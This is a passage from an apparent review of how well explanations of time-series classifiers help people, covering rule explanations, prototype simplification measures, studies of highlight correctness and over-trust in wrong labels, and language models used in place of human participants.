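| Both tasks: correct predictions | 78.4% | 86.1% |
| Both tasks: confidence | 2.9 | 3.9 |

With the rules for the pedestrian data, readers only have to look at the start of the curve. In one class it starts well above zero and drops, and in the other it starts near zero and stays flat. The heartbeat rules describe how fast the curve recovers after an early valley and the slope of a later stretch, using words such as "often" and "tends to". Participants said these rules were vague for borderline curves.

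The heartbeat result is worrying because the rules made people much more confident but hardly more accurate. Martí-Pérez and colleagues warn that such explanations could cause overconfidence where mistakes have serious consequences. For each dataset, they also tested three sets of rules on held-out series and showed participants only the best one, so an arbitrary set might help less. When GPT-5.1 wrote rules for the heartbeats several times, the sets differed considerably in meaning.

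Participants who were more familiar with time-series plots tended to make better predictions (a correlation of 0.51), while familiarity with machine learning made no clear difference. This suggests that a nurse who reads charts every day might do better than a programmer who does not, though the study did not include nurses.

Before the human study, the language model GPT-5.1 took the place of human participants on four datasets. It received the prototypes or the rules and predicted MiniRocket's labels. The table lists its results next to those of people who had seen only prototypes in an earlier experiment by the same group.

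| Dataset | People, prototypes | GPT-5.1, prototypes | GPT-5.1, rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinatown (pedestrians) | 66% | 70% | 97% |
| UMD (artificial shapes, three classes) | 96% | 38% | 92% |
| ECG200 (heartbeats) | 72% | 70% | 67% |
| SonyAIBORobotSurface1 (robot movements) | 72% | 58% | 57% |

On UMD, the rules raised the language model's accuracy from 38 per cent, little better than guessing, to 92 per cent, but people found the task easy and needed no help. The same model wrote and applied the rules, so it may have favoured wording that suits it. A language model can filter out useless rules with little effort, but its score does not predict how well people will do.

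### Drawing a prototype with fewer lines

A program can remove detail instead of adding words. *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues, 2025) tests four methods that keep a few points of a series and connect them with straight lines. One of them, the Ramer–Douglas–Peucker algorithm, starts with a line from the first point to the last. If the point farthest from this line is more than a set distance α away, the algorithm keeps that point and repeats the process on both sides of it.

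The series (0, 1, 0, 5, 0, 1, 0) has a spike between two small bumps. With α = 1, the program keeps the first, third, fourth, fifth and last points, and the result, (0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0), has the spike without the bumps. With α = 2, it keeps only the first point, the peak and the last point, and the narrow spike becomes a broad triangle, (0, 1.67, 3.33, 5, 3.33, 1.67, 0).

Two measures describe the result:

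- Complexity is the share of time points that the program keeps, averaged over many series. In the example it is 5/7 = 0.71 for α = 1 and 3/7 = 0.43 for α = 2.
- Loyalty is the share of series that the classifier labels the same way before and after simplification.

Loyalty can be misleading if one class is common. If a classifier labels 90 per cent of the original heartbeats normal and all the simplified ones normal, loyalty is 0.90 although the simplification has removed every sign of disease. The researchers therefore also compute

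kappa loyalty = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. In this example both are 0.90, so kappa loyalty is 0.

They tested the methods on 28 UCR datasets with series shorter than 200 steps, using a neural network as the classifier. The best method searches for the simplification with the smallest sum of squared errors plus a penalty for each segment. It needed 12 per cent of the time points on average to keep 80 per cent of the labels, and 22 per cent to keep 95 per cent. Ramer–Douglas–Peucker, which is much faster on long series, needed 12 and 26 per cent.

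The number of straight segments needed varied widely between datasets. A few were enough for smooth, repetitive recordings such as hand movements. For Adiac, which contains outlines of algae in 37 classes, Ramer–Douglas–Peucker needed an average of 138 segments to reach 95 per cent loyalty on series of 176 steps, so the result was hardly simpler than the original.

A loyal picture can still be a poor explanation, because loyalty depends on the label and not the reason for it. The researchers report that a single segment is enough for 85 per cent loyalty on ECG200 with Ramer–Douglas–Peucker. That segment is a straight line from the first value to the last, so it shows no heartbeat. They also report six segments for 80 per cent, so the single-segment figure may be an error, but the loyalty score would not reveal the problem.

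Loyalty is also an average. If it is 90 per cent and a display shows six simplified prototypes, there is about a 47 per cent chance that the classifier would label at least one of them differently from its original, provided the errors are independent. The program can run the classifier on each simplified prototype and add detail where the label has changed.

This evaluation used GPT-4.1 in place of people. The model learned from four simplified prototypes per class on eight two-class datasets, then predicted the network's labels for simplified test series. At the best level of detail for each dataset, it was right 82 per cent of the time on average, with 39 per cent of the points kept. On ECG200 it did best with 53 segments, although 12 were enough to keep 95 per cent of the network's labels. A human study would have to test whether people also need that much detail, since the UMD results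 show how far people and language models can differ.

### Right predictions for the wrong reason

All these forward simulation tests count correct predictions, but a person can predict correctly without knowing what the model uses. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people and artificial series. Their explanations highlighted parts of the curve rather than showing similar cases, but the experiment is better controlled than any of the studies with prototypes.

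Each series had 200 steps of random ups and downs, with a peak or a valley of 30 steps added somewhere. The peak or valley determined the label, which the researchers presented as an AI's decision. They knew which steps determined the label, so they could control how well the highlight covered them. One group saw highlights exactly on those steps, and for the others the researchers shifted the highlight to overlap them by 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Participants practised on 20 series with feedback and then predicted the labels of 20 more.

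| Overlap of highlight and true stretch | Correct predictions | Could name the pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so a highlight that was off by 9 of 30 steps was almost useless. The difference between the two best groups could be due to chance. Even with perfect highlights, some people predicted very well and others barely better than guessing, and only about a quarter could say that the AI looked for peaks and valleys. Some people who made accurate predictions described the wrong pattern.

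The participants also rated how well they understood the explanations. These ratings correlated with their accuracy only in the group with perfect highlights, so asking users whether an explanation is clear does not replace testing them.

A display of shapelets or prototypical parts shows a known case and its class as well as a highlight, so it might be easier to learn from than a highlight alone, but Baer and colleagues did not test that. Their result is still a reason for care with prototypical parts, because a display can easily mark a different stretch from the one the encoder used.

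### Trusting a wrong label

The best-known test of whether prototype explanations improve decisions comes from image recognition. *HIVE* (2021) describes experiments with nearly 1,000 participants on four methods, including ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a decision tree made of prototypical parts. The explanations made people trust the model's labels even when the labels were wrong, and people could not use them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

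*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the questionnaires because they asked for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, which people give inconsistently. It also objects that they sorted the prototypes by class and hid the similarity scores, so participants could not follow the model's steps. These objections are fair, and a display with all the scores might have led to better judgements. The concern about trust remains, though, because real displays also leave out much of the sum and the heartbeat rules had a similar effect on confidence.

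Other experiments support the concern. Baer and colleagues describe one by Morrison and colleagues, in which people identified birds with the help of an AI. Deliberately misleading explanations made participants less accurate, especially non-experts. Håvardstun and colleagues cite Ford and Keane, who found that similar examples help non-experts recognise correct labels, but that people struggle with wrong labels in an unfamiliar field. A patient or junior nurse comparing two heartbeats is in this position.

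For sequences, a comparable experiment would give clinicians recordings with and without prototypes, include some wrong labels, and count the correct diagnoses. No such study seems to exist. In industry, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues worked on site with 14 control room operators at two companies for *Evaluating explainability of time series models*, measuring which explanations the operators preferred, how satisfied they were and how well they could predict the model's output. The sample is too small to settle much, but the participants were the kind of people who would use such a model.

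### Experts who confirm an example

Most of the human evidence for shapelets comes from researchers who find a shapelet, show it to an expert, and report that it makes sense. The anthropologists who confirmed the arrowhead features and the cardiologist who explained the T wave are examples. Håvardstun and colleagues note that most human evaluations of explanations for time series have been qualitative and involved experts.

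An expert's confirmation that a shapelet makes sense can show that the program has found a feature that matters outside the dataset. It doesn't show that the expert would have understood the shapelet without the researchers' explanation, or that a different shapelet would have seemed less sensible. People are good at finding a reason for a pattern once they know that it separates two classes. Researchers also choose which examples to show, and papers have little space for ones that experts couldn't interpret.

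A controlled test need not be expensive. Researchers could mix a program's shapelets with random segments of the same length from the same recordings and ask cardiologists, without telling them which are which, to pick the ones that matter. For forward simulation, they could show one group of people the Gun/NoGun dip, the threshold and a set of new recordings, and count how often they predict "Gun" correctly. A second group would see the nearest whole recording instead of the dip and threshold. Ye and Keogh claimed in 2009 that a shapelet explains more than a neighbour does, but no one seems to have tested the claim this way.
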